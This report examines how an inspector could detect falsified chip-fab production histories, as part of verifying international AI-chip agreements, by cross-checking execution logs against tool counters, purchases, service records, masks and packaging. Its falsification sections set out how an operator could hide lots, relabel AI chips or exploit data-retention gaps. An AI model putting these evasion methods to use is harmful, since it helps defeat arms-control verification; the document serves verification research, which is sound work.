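# Detecting Falsified Semiconductor Fab Records by Cross-Checking Independent Sources

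## What a chip fab records, and why its production history might be checked

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes computer chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. Software directs the wafers through the plant and logs every step, mainly so that engineers can schedule the work and trace defects to their causes. The logs are also evidence of how many chips the fab has made. Cross-checking means comparing them with other traces of the same production, such as machine counters, chemical invoices and repair reports, to find out whether somebody has falsified the production history.

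Interest in such checks comes from proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence. The most capable AI systems run on large numbers of specialised processors (AI chips), and several proposals would have states register or limit those chips. Such a scheme needs a figure for how many chips already exist when it starts. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the stock in the millions and know of no central tracking, only public estimates that are often very uncertain. An error in the starting figure carries over into later counts. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, warn that an accounting based entirely on known chips is misleading if a state has made others in secret.

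The operator under suspicion holds the best evidence of a fab's past output. It runs the fab, declares the output and keeps the logs, while the inspector who checks the declaration was not there when the wafers were processed. The inspector also faces what Harack and colleagues describe as an uneven burden of proof. An operator can easily show the chips it admits to having made, but showing that it made no others is much harder and takes a lot of evidence of different kinds.

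### From wafer to chip

A modern fab works on wafers 300 millimetres across. Each blank wafer that enters production counts as one wafer start. Wafers travel in lots, usually of up to 25, inside a sealed carrier that an overhead rail system moves between machines, called tools. At each stop, a tool lays down a film, prints a pattern, etches material away, implants atoms, polishes, cleans or measures. Averroes' *Semiconductor Manufacturing Process*, a guide from a vendor of inspection software, gives a figure of over 1,000 steps for an advanced logic chip.

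Chips consist of many layers, so wafers return repeatedly to the same kinds of tools. A batch of wafers, called a lot, may go through the lithography tools, which print the patterns, dozens of times over several months. A wafer pass is one wafer going once through one process step in one tool. The wafer pass is often a more useful unit than the wafer start for comparing records, because chemical use, electricity use and machine wear all rise with the number of passes.

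This report uses an invented fab, called the illustrative fab, as an example. It declares 240,000 wafer starts a year and hides another 12,000, or 5 percent of the declared figure. Each wafer goes through lithography 70 times. The declared production is therefore 9,600 full lots of 25 wafers and 16.8 million lithography passes a year, and the hidden production is 480 lots and 840,000 passes.

Turning wafers into chips takes three more numbers. Some wafers never reach the end of the line. Those that do carry a certain number of dies, the rectangles of circuitry that become chips, and only some of the dies work. The share that works is the yield. So:

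chips = wafer starts × share of wafers that finish × dies per wafer × yield

Suppose that 95 percent of the illustrative fab's wafers finish, that each carries 60 large dies, and that 60 percent of the dies work. The 12,000 hidden wafers then yield 410,400 working dies. Some AI processors combine two dies in one package, so these dies would be enough for about 205,000 such processors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for large-scale computing at thousands of AI chips in use for several months. A 5 percent gap in a fab's records can therefore hide many times that number of chips.

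Yield matters at least as much as the wafer count. If the true yield on the declared wafers were 60 percent and the operator reported 50 percent, the operator would underreport output by about 1.37 million dies, more than three times what the hidden wafers produce. An inspector who has confirmed every wafer start still has to confirm the yield from the records of the electrical tests that sort good dies from bad.

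Fabs also do a lot of work that never produces a chip. Staff scrap wafers that break or that a faulty step ruins. If a printed pattern is misaligned, they strip it off and repeat the lithography, which is called rework. They run test wafers to check that the tools are working properly, and these use tool time and chemicals too. An honest fab's counter readings and purchases will therefore exceed what its finished wafers required, by an amount that varies from month to month. The inspector has to know that amount before drawing conclusions from a surplus.

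### One lot at one step

The manufacturing execution system (MES) is the software that directs lots through the fab. It keeps an execution log of which lot went through which step, in which tool, and when. The log is the natural starting point for a count, but each step leaves other records as well.

When a lot of 25 wafers is due for lithography, the MES picks a tool, the rail system delivers the carrier, and the MES opens an entry for the step. The tool and the fab's host computer then exchange messages in formats that the industry association SEMI has standardised. *Introduction to the SEMI Standards* (Cimetrix, 2020), a primer from a supplier of factory-connection software, compares this exchange to a telephone call. The transport standard HSMS, which runs over Ethernet, is the telephone line. SECS-II, a large library of numbered messages, is the language. GEM supplies the subject of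 the conversation by specifying which message a tool sends in which situation.

Fabs that handle 300-millimetre wafers add further standards to GEM, some of which are directly relevant to counting wafers. Under the carrier standard, E87, a tool may not process a carrier's contents until it has a verified carrier identity and slot map (a list of the slots that hold wafers), so a wafer count exists before processing begins. The host sends a process job (E40) that names the recipe and the wafers it applies to. While the tool runs, E90 messages track each wafer between positions inside it, E157 messages report each step of the recipe, and E116 messages report the tool's state without operator input.

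Another standard, E148, synchronises the clocks of all the equipment in the factory so that engineers or an inspector can line up entries from different machines. But clocks that follow one source share its errors, so if that source is a server inside the fab, matching timestamps on two records are poor evidence that the date is right.

The standards specify what a tool must report in more detail than what happens to the report afterwards. GEM, as Cimetrix explains, does not define how the host behaves. The fab therefore largely decides whether to archive the messages or discard them once the host has acted on them, and how long any of these records last varies by system.

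During the exposure, sensors in the tool take time-stamped readings of light dose, focus, temperature and much else. These readings, called trace data, usually go to a separate database where process engineers look for machines that have begun to drift. The tool also keeps counters, which are running totals of wafers processed, hours of operation or pulses from the light source. Afterwards a measuring tool checks the width of the printed lines and their alignment with the layer underneath on a few wafers from the lot. If the result is good, the MES closes the entry and picks the next step. Otherwise, the lot goes to rework and the log gains another entry.

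Other traces build up more slowly and cover many lots at once. The light-sensitive resist on those 25 wafers came from a bottle connected to the tool. The fab's purchasing and stock systems have entries for that bottle, and the supplier has an invoice. Tool parts also wear out after enough passes. The fab's maintenance system logs each replacement, and if the tool's manufacturer did the work, it has its own service report, which may include a counter reading.

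The table shows who usually holds each record in the industry. An inspector would have to confirm these arrangements at a given fab.

| Record | Keeper | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Execution log | The fab, in the MES database | The fab's database administrators |
| Tool-to-host messages | The fab's host computers, if it archives them | The fab's IT staff |
| Trace data | The fab's equipment database; sometimes the tool's own disk | The fab's engineers and IT staff |
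| Tool counters | The tool's controller | The manufacturer; fab staff if they have service access |
| Past counter readings | The manufacturer, in its service reports | The manufacturer |
| Wafer measurements and die tests | The fab, or an outside firm that does the testing | Whoever runs the database |
| Purchases and stock | The fab's business system; each supplier's accounts | The fab for its own copy, the supplier for the other |
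| Maintenance | The fab's maintenance system; the manufacturer's files | The fab for its own copy, the manufacturer for the other |
| Electricity and water use | The utility company; the fab's internal meters | The utility for its bills, the fab for its meters |

### Independence between records

An independent source is a record that the people who could alter the execution log could not alter on their own. Independence depends on who controls the records, so keeping them in separate databases does not guarantee it. If one IT department administers the separate servers that hold the message archive, the trace data and the measurements, a forger with that department's help can change all three, although this takes more work than changing the execution log alone.

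A copy of a record cannot independently confirm it. A monthly output report that the fab generates from its execution log will repeat whatever the log contains, no matter how many offices file it. The exception is a copy that left the fab before the log was altered, because the forger would have to retrieve it to hide the change.

Whether a source is independent also depends on who the forger is. The local electricity company is an independent source if a plant manager is deceiving head office, but a government behind the deception may be able to instruct the electricity company, the domestic chemical suppliers and the customs service. Scher and Thiergart have in mind states like this, which might spend billions of dollars on evading verification. Against such states, fewer sources remain independent, mainly the files of foreign suppliers and toolmakers and anything that outsiders recorded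 at the time.

The method is based on the idea that a false history must agree with every surviving record of the same events. Suppose the operator of the illustrative fab deletes 480 lots from the execution log. At 1,000 steps a lot, that means removing about 480,000 entries, which takes little work for someone who controls the database. But the lithography tools still made 840,000 more passes than the altered log accounts for. The fab also bought resist for those passes, and parts wore out sooner. The operator has to alter each surviving record of this extra work, find an innocent explanation for it, or hope that a 5 percent discrepancy is lost in the ordinary variation of scrap, rework and testing.

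If two records contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which one or why. Agreement is harder to interpret, because records agree both when the declaration is honest and when a forger has altered all of them to match. An inspector therefore learns more from agreement when more of the matching sources are independent, and when their figures are precise enough to reveal a discrepancy of the size the inspector is looking for.

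Nuclear inspectors already cross-check sources. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares what a state reports with what the agency collects in its own inspections and with information from other sources, including news reports and what other states volunteer. Facilities submit itemised lists of their nuclear material, and the agency compares the lists with its own findings to detect loss or diversion.

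A small case from Syria shows the principle applied to paper records. Syria told the IAEA that certain material was for shielding radiation-therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its intended use as acid filtration. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, cites this as a sign of how difficult it can be for states to craft credible cover stories.

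The Syrian case is only partly comparable to a fab inspection. It involved a single statement about a single material, and one document was enough to expose the conflict. A fab inspector would be looking for a 5 percent excess among millions of routine transactions. The IAEA can also compare a state's reports with its own measurements, but a fab inspector who arrives years after the wafers have left must rely on records that other people made for other purposes.

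### Fabs in proposals for AI agreements

Some writers on AI agreements have discussed fabs, mostly with a focus on future production. Baker considers how a state might acquire uncounted AI chips by under-reporting output at a declared fab, running undeclared machines there, or building a secret fab. To catch under-reporting, Baker suggests installing instruments on the chip-making machines or their power systems, monitoring the fab's purchases for undeclared materials, and permanently monitoring the site's exits for undeclared chip shipments. Baker offers these measures to show that methods from nuclear arms control could carry over to AI, and states explicitly that they are not policy recommendations.

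All of these methods observe production as it happens, but some are more useful than others for checking past years. Purchase orders and electricity bills may still exist, so an inspector can attempt those comparisons afterward. If nobody set up a checkpoint at the gate at the time, there are no checkpoint records to examine.

Scher and Thiergart list fab inspections among their verification mechanisms. Inspectors would use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to check that a plant has the manufacturing capacity it claims and is not producing or distributing chips without authorisation. Scher and Thiergart consider new cutting-edge chips comparatively easy to track because fewer than 20 facilities make them. To find existing chips, they would rely on declarations by states, new laws and the small number of companies that make the chips, and they expect to locate a significant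 fraction this way. Production records could help show how many chips remain unlocated.

Two large catalogues followed in 2025. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification for how AI chips are used, ranging from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programmes. One goal is to establish that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A trustworthy production total would help, because inspectors would know how many chips they should be able to find. Harack and colleagues call verification of the chip supply chain important for many agreements, but leave its details to other publications.

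They do raise the objection that the leading chipmakers owe their position partly to trade secrets, which mutual verification of production could expose, so firms and governments would strongly resist verification. An execution log, for example, records the order of the process steps and the tools that perform them. An inspector interested in quantities wouldn't need the recipes and could perhaps accept coded names for the steps. But a competitor could still learn a good deal about a fab's capacity from dates and counts alone, and about its yield if the test results were included.

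*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes easing this problem with neutral third-party verifiers and methods of sharing data that preserve privacy. The paper is about the integrity of chips, meaning whether anyone has tampered with the hardware between design and manufacture, and it concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. A fab could make sound chips and still misreport how many it made, but a neutral body that firms trusted with evidence about integrity might also be able to examine evidence about quantity.

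Such a body would need the authority to demand records. Krawec rates a related idea, a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware, as having low feasibility for now because no central organisation has the power to require it.

No published test of this kind of cross-check at a working fab is known, either on genuine past records or on records altered for the test. A chipmaker or a government may have run one privately. The evidence for the method is therefore indirect, and it does not establish an error rate for a fab. It comes from how fab data systems work, the experience of nuclear and biological weapons inspectors, and cases in which investigators exposed falsified records in other industries.

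Outsiders would struggle to fill the gap because fabs rarely share their data. *ForgetMeNot* (2025), a study of the fluorinated chemicals used in chipmaking, describes fabrication data as typically proprietary and draws instead on public datasets and on FabSim, a simulator that covers over 300 process steps. In a first trial, researchers could use a similar simulator to generate a year of honest records, then remove 480 lots from the execution log and see which comparisons reveal the deletion. The result would depend on the scrap and rework rates they assumed, and real fabs keep their actual rates private.

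## How production records could be falsified, and what each change would contradict

An agreement's restrictions determine what an operator would want to hide. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives a maximum number of chips and a list of authorised designs as examples of rules that fab inspections could enforce. An operator that exceeded the maximum could hide the excess by removing wafers from the records. An operator that made unauthorised designs could keep every wafer in the log and relabel the unauthorised ones as an authorised design.

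In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect fab inspections to establish the quantity and nature of the chips. They list doctored logs as a way to evade data-centre inspections, but the only way they mention to evade fab inspections is to conceal manufacturing capacity. How a fab's log could be falsified, and what each change would contradict, must therefore be inferred from how fab data systems work.

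### Missing wafers

The most direct way to falsify the records is to leave lots out of the execution log, either by deleting their entries afterwards or by running them without opening entries in the MES. In both cases, tool counts and resist purchases would be higher than the logged lots would require. A deleted lot went through the normal system, so the message archive and the trace database may still contain it. A lot that never entered the MES leaves fewer records, but its tools were processing wafers during hours when the log shows them idle.

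The operator would have to account for those hours. If the illustrative fab has 15 lithography tools that each handle 200 wafers an hour, the 840,000 hidden passes take 4,200 tool-hours a year, or about 46 minutes a day on each tool. The operator could log the tools as idle or under repair for that time. False idle time conflicts with the tool's counters and with its power and gas use. A false repair also conflicts with the maintenance files, because a real one often involves a new part or a visit from the manufacturer's technician.

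The 15 tools could make about 26.3 million passes a year if they ran without a break. This is far more than both the declared 16.8 million and the true 17.64 million, so idle time in the records is easy to believe. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to estimate the most it could produce. Here, that upper limit would expose only a much larger falsification.

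### Wafers logged as scrap or tests

An operator can also log every wafer but falsely claim that some never became products. Suppose the illustrative fab logs all 252,000 wafer starts. About 5 percent, or 12,600, really are lost. If the operator also writes off the 11,400 hidden wafers that finished, the recorded loss rises to 24,000 wafers, or 9.5 percent. That is high by the fab's past record, but a fab introducing a difficult new process might honestly report the same loss.

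Which records contradict a falsely reported loss depends on where in the process the loss was logged. If a wafer was logged as broken at step 400 of 1,000, the tools that performed the remaining 600 steps have unexplained passes on their counters. If it was logged as failing its final inspection, the counters and material purchases match the log, because the wafer went through every step. The contradicting evidence is then outside the production line, where a packaging plant received wafers that were logged as scrap, or the waste contractor collected too little silicon. A 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 128 grams, so 11,400 of them should have added roughly 1.5 tonnes to the scrap.

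A fab could also hide production by recording it as engineering or test runs. Fabs process experimental lots to adjust recipes, and nobody expects these to yield chips for sale. An extra 480 lots a year is about nine a week, which might seem normal at a fab developing a new process. But real experiments tend to vary the recipe and often stop partway, so it would be odd for hundreds of them to follow the full production route unchanged and then go to a packaging plant.

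### AI chips under another name

Relabelling is harder to detect because the total number of wafers stays correct. If the illustrative fab makes the 240,000 wafers it declares but logs 12,000 AI-chip wafers as phone-chip wafers, its wafer purchases still match the log. The tool counters also match if both products need 70 lithography passes per wafer. Even if the phone chip needs only 60, the log falls 120,000 passes short of the counters, a gap of 0.7 percent that ordinary rework could explain.

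Only records tied to a particular product can establish which chips the fab made. The most useful are records of photomasks, the patterned plates a lithography tool uses to print each layer. Every chip design needs its own set, so the mask maker's orders and the tools' records of which masks they loaded both show what the fab was printing. Test results also help, since a wafer with 60 large dies produces very different data from one with several hundred small ones. AI processors usually share a package with stacks of fast memory, so packaging records and memory purchases can help distinguish them from other chips.

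A process name alone is weak evidence. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how the Chinese memory maker CXMT renamed a manufacturing process just after a change in the US export rules moved it outside the restricted range. CXMT began calling the process 19 nanometres instead of 17 or 18.5, although the process itself had not changed. The report does not show that CXMT falsified a production log, but an inspector who sorted wafers by process name would have put the same product into two categories.

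A fab can also hold a false record without lying. Patel and colleagues report that the Chinese technology company Huawei obtained thousands of advanced wafers from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC by ordering through other firms. In such a case, the record has the correct wafer count but a misleading customer name. The design would still be available to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that foundries (fabs that make chips for other companies) have considerable insight into what they print, and that outside laboratories can infer a finished chip's performance by taking it apart.

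A dismantled chip shows what the fab made, but not how many others exist or whether the log included that chip. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) describes a method that identifies counterfeit memory chips from their electrical behaviour. The method can't pick out chips that a foundry overproduced from the genuine design, because they have the same features as authorised ones. A chip from a hidden lot would likewise look ordinary unless it carried a serial number that the inspector could trace.

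### Which records should disagree

An operator might also move production to an earlier date, such as before an agreement took effect, or attribute it to another fab. Changing the dates leaves long-run totals intact, but the log then contradicts monthly bills and dated service visits. It can even show a lot being processed in a tool that had not yet been delivered. If work is attributed to another fab, the counters at the fab that did the work show more production than its log, and the counters at the other fab show less.

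In the table, "yes" means a source should disagree with the log, "weak" means any disagreement would be small or hard to interpret, and "no" means the source should match the log. "Timing" means the totals match but the dates conflict. The entries assume nobody has altered the other source.

| Falsification | Tool counters | Materials | Utilities | Vendor service records | Masks | Packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
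| Lots deleted or never logged | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI chips logged as another product | Weak | Weak | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Good wafers logged as scrap | Yes, if scrapped early | Yes, if scrapped early | Weak | Weak | Yes, if scrapped early | Yes |
| Production logged as engineering or test runs | No | No | No | No | Weak | Yes |
| Busy tools logged as idle or under repair | Yes | Weak | Weak | Yes, for repairs | Yes | No |
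| Dates moved | Timing | Timing | Timing | Timing | Timing | Timing |
| Work attributed to another site | Yes, at both sites | Yes, at both sites | Weak | Yes | Weak | No |

Utility records are a poor check because much of a fab's electricity goes to air handling and cooling, which run whether or not a few extra wafers pass through. Packaging records work best against false claims about what happened to a wafer, but they are less useful when the operator packages its own chips, because it then controls those records too.

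### One hidden lot

The scale of the forger's task is easier to see with a single lot. Suppose the operator of the illustrative fab made one of the 480 hidden lots in the normal way and wants to remove it two years later. At average rates, its 25 wafers would have left traces in:

- the stock system, which issued 25 blank wafers to the line
- the execution log, with about 1,000 entries
- the rail system's history of the carrier's journeys
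- the archived messages and trace data from the tools
- the lithography tools' counters and mask records, covering 1,750 passes
- the measurements on sampled wafers
- the electrical test results for 1,425 dies, of which 855 worked
- the packaging plant's receipts and its output of about 427 two-die processors
- the shipping papers, the customer's invoice and the payment
- the weekly output reports and the accounts, which put a value on unfinished wafers

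The missing lot's 1,750 passes are about one ten-thousandth of the fab's declared annual total, so no counter, chemical invoice or electricity bill could reveal the lot by quantity alone. Records that list individual wafers can reveal it, because even one trace file for a wafer missing from the log contradicts the log.

The fab's own staff keep most of the itemised records, so the operator could have altered them. Outsiders' records are more independent, but they are mostly totals. A single lot would not show up in those totals, though all 480 together might. An outside packaging firm is a useful exception, since it receives wafers lot by lot and keeps its own receipts.

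### False at the time or edited later

Someone could have entered false data while the wafers were moving through the fab, or changed true data years later. A 2020 experiment shows how easily software can accept a false value during production. *Attacks on Smart Manufacturing Systems*, a report by Maggi and Pogliani for the security company Trend Micro and the Politecnico di Milano, describes a teaching line with seven stations that assembled toy mobile phones. The line's MES kept its work plans in a database, where a value of 2 made one station drill on the right and a value of 1 made it drill on the left.

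The researchers changed a 2 to a 1. When an operator then placed a normal order for a hole on the right, the station drilled it on the left. The MES had not authenticated the database and could not validate individual records. When the researchers instead entered a 5, which matched no valid instruction, the station raised an error and production stopped. Trend Micro also says in its summary of the work that altered camera results made defective pieces pass as "OK", but the full report mentions this attack only as a possibility.

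This is limited evidence about fabs. The line was a small teaching system, and the researchers altered a work instruction, whereas a forger hiding past output would alter past records. The researchers also acted as intruders, but a fab operator falsifying its own log already has access to the database, so better protection against intruders would not prevent the falsification. The most relevant detail is that the hole on the wrong side of the toy contradicted the order, even though the software had detected nothing.

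Later work found a similar weakness in the messages between fab tools and their host computers. In *Cyberattacks and Vociferous Implications on SECS/GEM Communications in Industry 4.0 Ecosystem*, Laghari, Manickam and colleagues (2021) injected forged messages into an emulated connection, and the receiver accepted them in every trial. Golra, of the equipment-software company Agileo Automation, writes in a post for SEMI that a task force is now working to secure this communication. Any improvement will not secure messages that fabs have already archived.

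A false entry made when the wafers are processed greatly helps the forger, because weekly reports, accounts and backups all repeat it. But engineers use the log to find out why chips fail. If it is wrong about the hidden wafers, they cannot do this for those wafers unless the fab keeps a second, accurate log, which an inspector might find. The operator also needs a motive to falsify records years before the inspection. Some Chinese fabs have had one since 2022 because of US export controls.

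Editing the log later requires no such foresight, but by then the true figures have been copied into other records. The illustrative fab started about 194 lots a week, and after the deletion its log shows about 185. Every old weekly report now differs from the log by about nine lots, and any backups, budget files and customer reports based on the original log also conflict with it. The operator has to find all the copies, including those that belong to other companies. The edit may also leave traces in the database.

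Some systems make this comparison automatically. In *Blockchain application in simulated environment for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2021), an attacker altered stored plant data, and the simulated system detected the change by comparing the data with fingerprints it had saved separately. This check cannot detect data that was already false when the system took the fingerprint.

### An insider, a company or a state

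How many contradictions survive also depends on how many people cooperate. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (Al Shaikh, Monjil et al., 2022) distinguishes an untrustworthy foundry from a rogue employee in a trustworthy one, either of which might ship defective chips without permission. A lone employee can falsify the records their job gives them access to, but colleagues in other departments will keep producing accurate ones. They might steal some good dies and log them as failures. Hiding 12,000 wafers a year would be far harder, because somebody has to package and sell more than 400,000 dies.

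A company can make all its internal records agree with each other. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites an indictment from that year as an example of how on-site inspections can go wrong. US prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, one of them an executive, of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The charges don't concern fab records, but they show why a manager's signature on an inventory is weak evidence if managers may be involved in falsifying it.

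A company that owns the sensors can falsify physical measurements too. *Cyber-Physical Taint Analysis in Multi-stage Manufacturing Systems (MMS)* (2021) argues that tampering which is hard to see in a factory's data may still show up in electrical waveforms or product quality. This assumes that the sensors are trustworthy, which is reasonable when a factory is defending itself against hackers but not when the company itself is the forger. The company could still be exposed by its suppliers, its customers, or the employees who had to take part in the deception.

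A state can also pressure many of those outsiders, so agreement among its domestic records proves little. Scher and Thiergart judge that building a secret chip supply chain would be very difficult, which gives a state a reason to hide production inside a declared fab instead.

### When two fabs work as one

Accurate records can still mislead an inspector who compares records from only one building. According to Patel and colleagues, an automated overhead track connects two fabs belonging to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. One makes advanced chips and is on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. The other officially runs older processes and can import many tools that the first cannot. Patel and colleagues regard the two as effectively a single fab. They infer from the track that the fabs share tools, but do not report observing traffic on it.

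Such a neighbour could greatly reduce the surplus that a cross-check finds. Suppose the illustrative fab has one and sends the hidden wafers there for 50 of their 70 lithography passes. The declared fab's counters then record only 240,000 hidden passes, and the surplus falls from 5 percent to 1.4 percent. The neighbour's counters record the other 600,000, which an inspector with access only to the declared fab would not see.

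Purchase and delivery records can also give the wrong location or user for a tool. Patel and colleagues note that a fab can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any building. The buyer named on an invoice is not always the user either. The Express Tribune reported that in September 2025 the US government added two Chinese firms to the Entity List for acquiring equipment for SMIC companies in Beijing. McGuire (2025) told the US Congress that measures aimed at individual entities cannot keep up with China's fast construction and complex corporate structures.

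Baker recounts that an earlier IAEA system for nuclear inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. To avoid missing undeclared buildings at a fab, the inspector would first have to find out which buildings the wafers could reach, and then ask for the counters, purchases and service records of all of them.

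## Finding out which records still exist

Some of the records that could contradict a false log will be gone by the time an inspector asks for them. Fabs routinely delete data, usually the most detailed first. The inspector needs to know how long each record normally lasts, who else might have a copy, and how much detail remains once the original is gone.

### Why fabs discard data

Engineers mostly look at fab data when something has gone wrong. A January 2021 article in *Semiconductor Engineering*, *Too Much Fab And Test Data, Low Utilization*, estimates that nobody looks at 80 percent or more of the data the chip supply chain collects. Keeping that data costs money, and a larger database takes longer to search. *Transforming Siloed Manufacturing Data into Unified Insights* (Sampathkumaran and Schneider, 2025) describes how Intel's IT staff put its engineers on what they jokingly call a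 "data diet". The engineers gather huge amounts of data while developing a process. Once the process works, they and the IT staff remove what they no longer need from the data warehouse, Intel's main database for manufacturing history.

Trace data from the tools' sensors can take up an enormous amount of space. A rough estimate for a large fab needs the number of tools, the number of sensors on each and the bytes each sensor produces per hour. INFICON's *FabGuard Deployment of Analysis Server Fab-Wide*, a newsletter item from a vendor of monitoring software, describes a factory with 650 tools. PDF Solutions, which sells software for analysing fab data, puts the number of sensors on a modern tool at 100 to 200, so 150 is a reasonable middle value. At 10 readings a second, which Semiconductor Engineering's article treats as typical, a sensor produces 36,000 readings an hour. If each reading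 takes 16 bytes for the time and the value, that is 576 kilobytes. So:

650 tools × 150 sensors × 576 kilobytes per hour ≈ 56 gigabytes per hour ≈ 490 terabytes per year

The estimate depends heavily on the sampling rate, and some lithography sensors can take up to 50,000 readings a second. Intel's figures suggest that fabs do not store every reading. Sampathkumaran and Schneider report 6 billion sensor readings a day at each factory, whereas the estimate implies 84 billion. Intel's warehouse holds about 800 terabytes per site, including all other manufacturing data, and the estimated readings alone would fill that in about 20 months. Intel may sample its sensors less often than the estimate assumes, or discard most readings before they reach the warehouse.

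### From readings to totals

Fabs can discard raw readings because summaries are enough for most daily work. According to PDF Solutions' *Analysis Ready FDC in the Age of AI and Big Data Semiconductor Manufacturing*, the monitoring software selects time windows within each recipe step and calculates a few statistics for each sensor, such as the mean, maximum, minimum, standard deviation and slope. An alarm goes off if one of these statistics leaves its normal range. At 10 readings a second, the software reduces a sensor's 600 readings from a 60-second window to those five numbers.

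A summary of the raw readings still shows that a particular wafer went through a particular step, but it loses the shape of the signal, including the small fluctuations that are hard to invent. Engineers sometimes use the raw readings to find the cause of a fault, so fabs have a reason to keep them for a while, but they rarely publish how long.

Every such reduction makes forgery easier. In the illustrative fab, the hidden wafers occupied the lithography tools for 4,200 hours a year. If the raw readings survive, the operator must replace about 23 billion of them with readings that look like those of idle tools. If only the summaries survive, the operator must delete the summaries for 840,000 passes. If the fab has kept only monthly totals for each of its 15 lithography tools, the operator must change 180 numbers. If it has kept only an annual total for the whole lithography area, the operator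 must change one.

Software could produce the 23 billion false readings, but they would have to be consistent across 150 sensors on each tool. A total has no such detail to check, so an operator can wait for the fab's normal deletion schedule to remove the readings and then alter what is left.

### Logs and message queues on the tools

A tool's computer keeps event logs, often of a fixed size. On tools that run Windows, the administrator chooses what happens when a log is full. Microsoft's *EventLog.OverflowAction Property* lists the options: overwrite the oldest entry, keep entries for a minimum number of days, or never overwrite older entries. With the first option, the log covers a shorter period on a busier tool. A log with room for 500,000 events covers 25 days on a tool that records 20,000 a day. Running the tool through repeated test cycles would push out older entries sooner.

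The messages that a tool sends to the fab's host computer are a separate record. If the network fails, a tool may be able to queue its messages and deliver them later, which the GEM communication standard calls spooling. PDF Solutions explains the requirements in a blog post that quotes the standard's 2017 edition. Spooling is optional, but a tool that has it must set aside enough permanent storage for all the queued messages from at least one processing cycle. The messages must survive a power cut. The host can switch spooling off or order the tool to purge the queue. SEMI lists a technical revision of GEM from July 2025, but a fab's older tools may still follow earlier editions.

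Even with spooling on, a tool might not queue every message. Mitsubishi Electric's *Melsec iQ-R Series*, a manual for factory controllers, tells engineers to select the messages they must not lose. *Spooling State Model*, an unofficial template for documenting a tool's GEM interface, includes alarms and event reports in the queue but makes trace data optional.

GEM's OverWriteSpool setting controls what happens when the queue is full. If it is off, the tool drops new messages, and if it is on, new messages replace the oldest. Suppose a queue holds 10,000 messages, the tool produces 2,000 an hour and the network is down for 12 hours. The queue fills after five hours, so only messages from the first five hours survive if the setting is off, and only those from the last five survive if it is on.

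A tool clears its queue after delivering the messages, so an inspector will seldom find old production data there. The queue is more useful for checking whether a network failure explains a gap in the host's archive. The template includes a count of messages lost because the queue was full. *Variables Definition*, from the same set of documents, also lists the times when queuing started and when the queue filled. If the gap begins two days before queuing did, the network failure does not explain all of it. These values may cover only the latest failure unless the host archived them.

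### Counters that go back to zero

Many tool counters exist to tell technicians when a part is due for cleaning or replacement. The technician sets the counter back to zero after the work, which erases the running total. A reading of 30,000 wafers then covers only the period since the last service. To recover the full history, the inspector needs the value just before every reset:

total passes = sum of the readings just before each reset + current reading

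Maintenance files do not always include those values. If they contain only dates, the inspector has to assume that technicians reset the counters on schedule. If the illustrative fab services a lithography part every 100,000 passes, the declared production would lead to 168 resets a year across the 15 tools, and the true production to about 176. But if the technicians did the work 5 percent early on average, the declared production alone would lead to about 177. The inspector could not then detect the hidden wafers from the number of resets, even if nobody had altered the maintenance files.

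Some tools also have lifetime counters that normal maintenance does not reset. A replacement controller or a fresh software installation may reset these too, unless a technician enters the old value. The installation may also erase the tool's local logs. A fab has good reason to wipe a tool's disk before selling it, because the recipes on it are trade secrets.

The fab may not keep its database copy long after the machine leaves. Sampathkumaran and Schneider write that Intel retains data about tools that are still in use, which suggests that data about retired tools is easier to discard. An inspector should ask for a list of every tool that left the fab during the period and where each one went, because the buyer may still have the original controller and its lifetime counter.

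### Execution logs in the archive

The execution log lasts longer than most sensor data, but not necessarily in its original form. Intel's MES handles about a million transactions a minute. According to Sampathkumaran and Schneider, software condenses these to about 200,000 records per site every five minutes. If both figures refer to one site, about 25 transactions become one record. An inspector can still count wafers if many intermediate messages are lost, as long as the tool, the lot, and the start and finish times remain.

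Intel then stores the data by age. It leaves the latest six months uncompressed because engineers consult them often, and lightly compresses the next six months. After a year, it heavily compresses the data it still needs and keeps it in the warehouse for two years. It moves the rest to offline files. Staff can quickly restore archived data from the last seven years for audits.

In late 2026, a seven-year archive goes back to late 2019, well before the US export controls of 2022. Intel is only one company, though. It also sets retention separately for each kind of data, so its seven-year archive may not contain every step of every lot.

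Offline files can reveal more than the live database because staff may have archived them before anybody edited the log. Intel also keeps a copy of every factory's data in a central warehouse, which takes over if a site's system fails. That copy could expose forgery by someone with access only to the site, but not forgery by the company's management.

A fab can lose old records innocently when it moves to new database software. When Intel replaced its older databases, it copied the data across, checked that nothing was missing and began retiring the old systems 48 hours after the final switch. A forger could use such a move to leave out selected lots. The inspector should ask for the last backup of the old system and the results of the check for missing data, since the row counts before and after the move should match.

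### Quality records and the advantage of car chips

How long a lot's history survives may depend on the market the chips were sold into. Texas Instruments' *General Quality Guidelines* (2023) divide the company's records into more than 50 categories, with different retention periods for different markets. For automotive products, the company keeps lot histories, reliability results and design reviews for 15 years. A revision published in Japanese (Texas Instruments, 2025) gives the same period. Texas Instruments' *Annual Paper Audit* (2025) adds that staff record completed rework in the lot history, which would help an inspector work out how many extra passes were legitimate rework.

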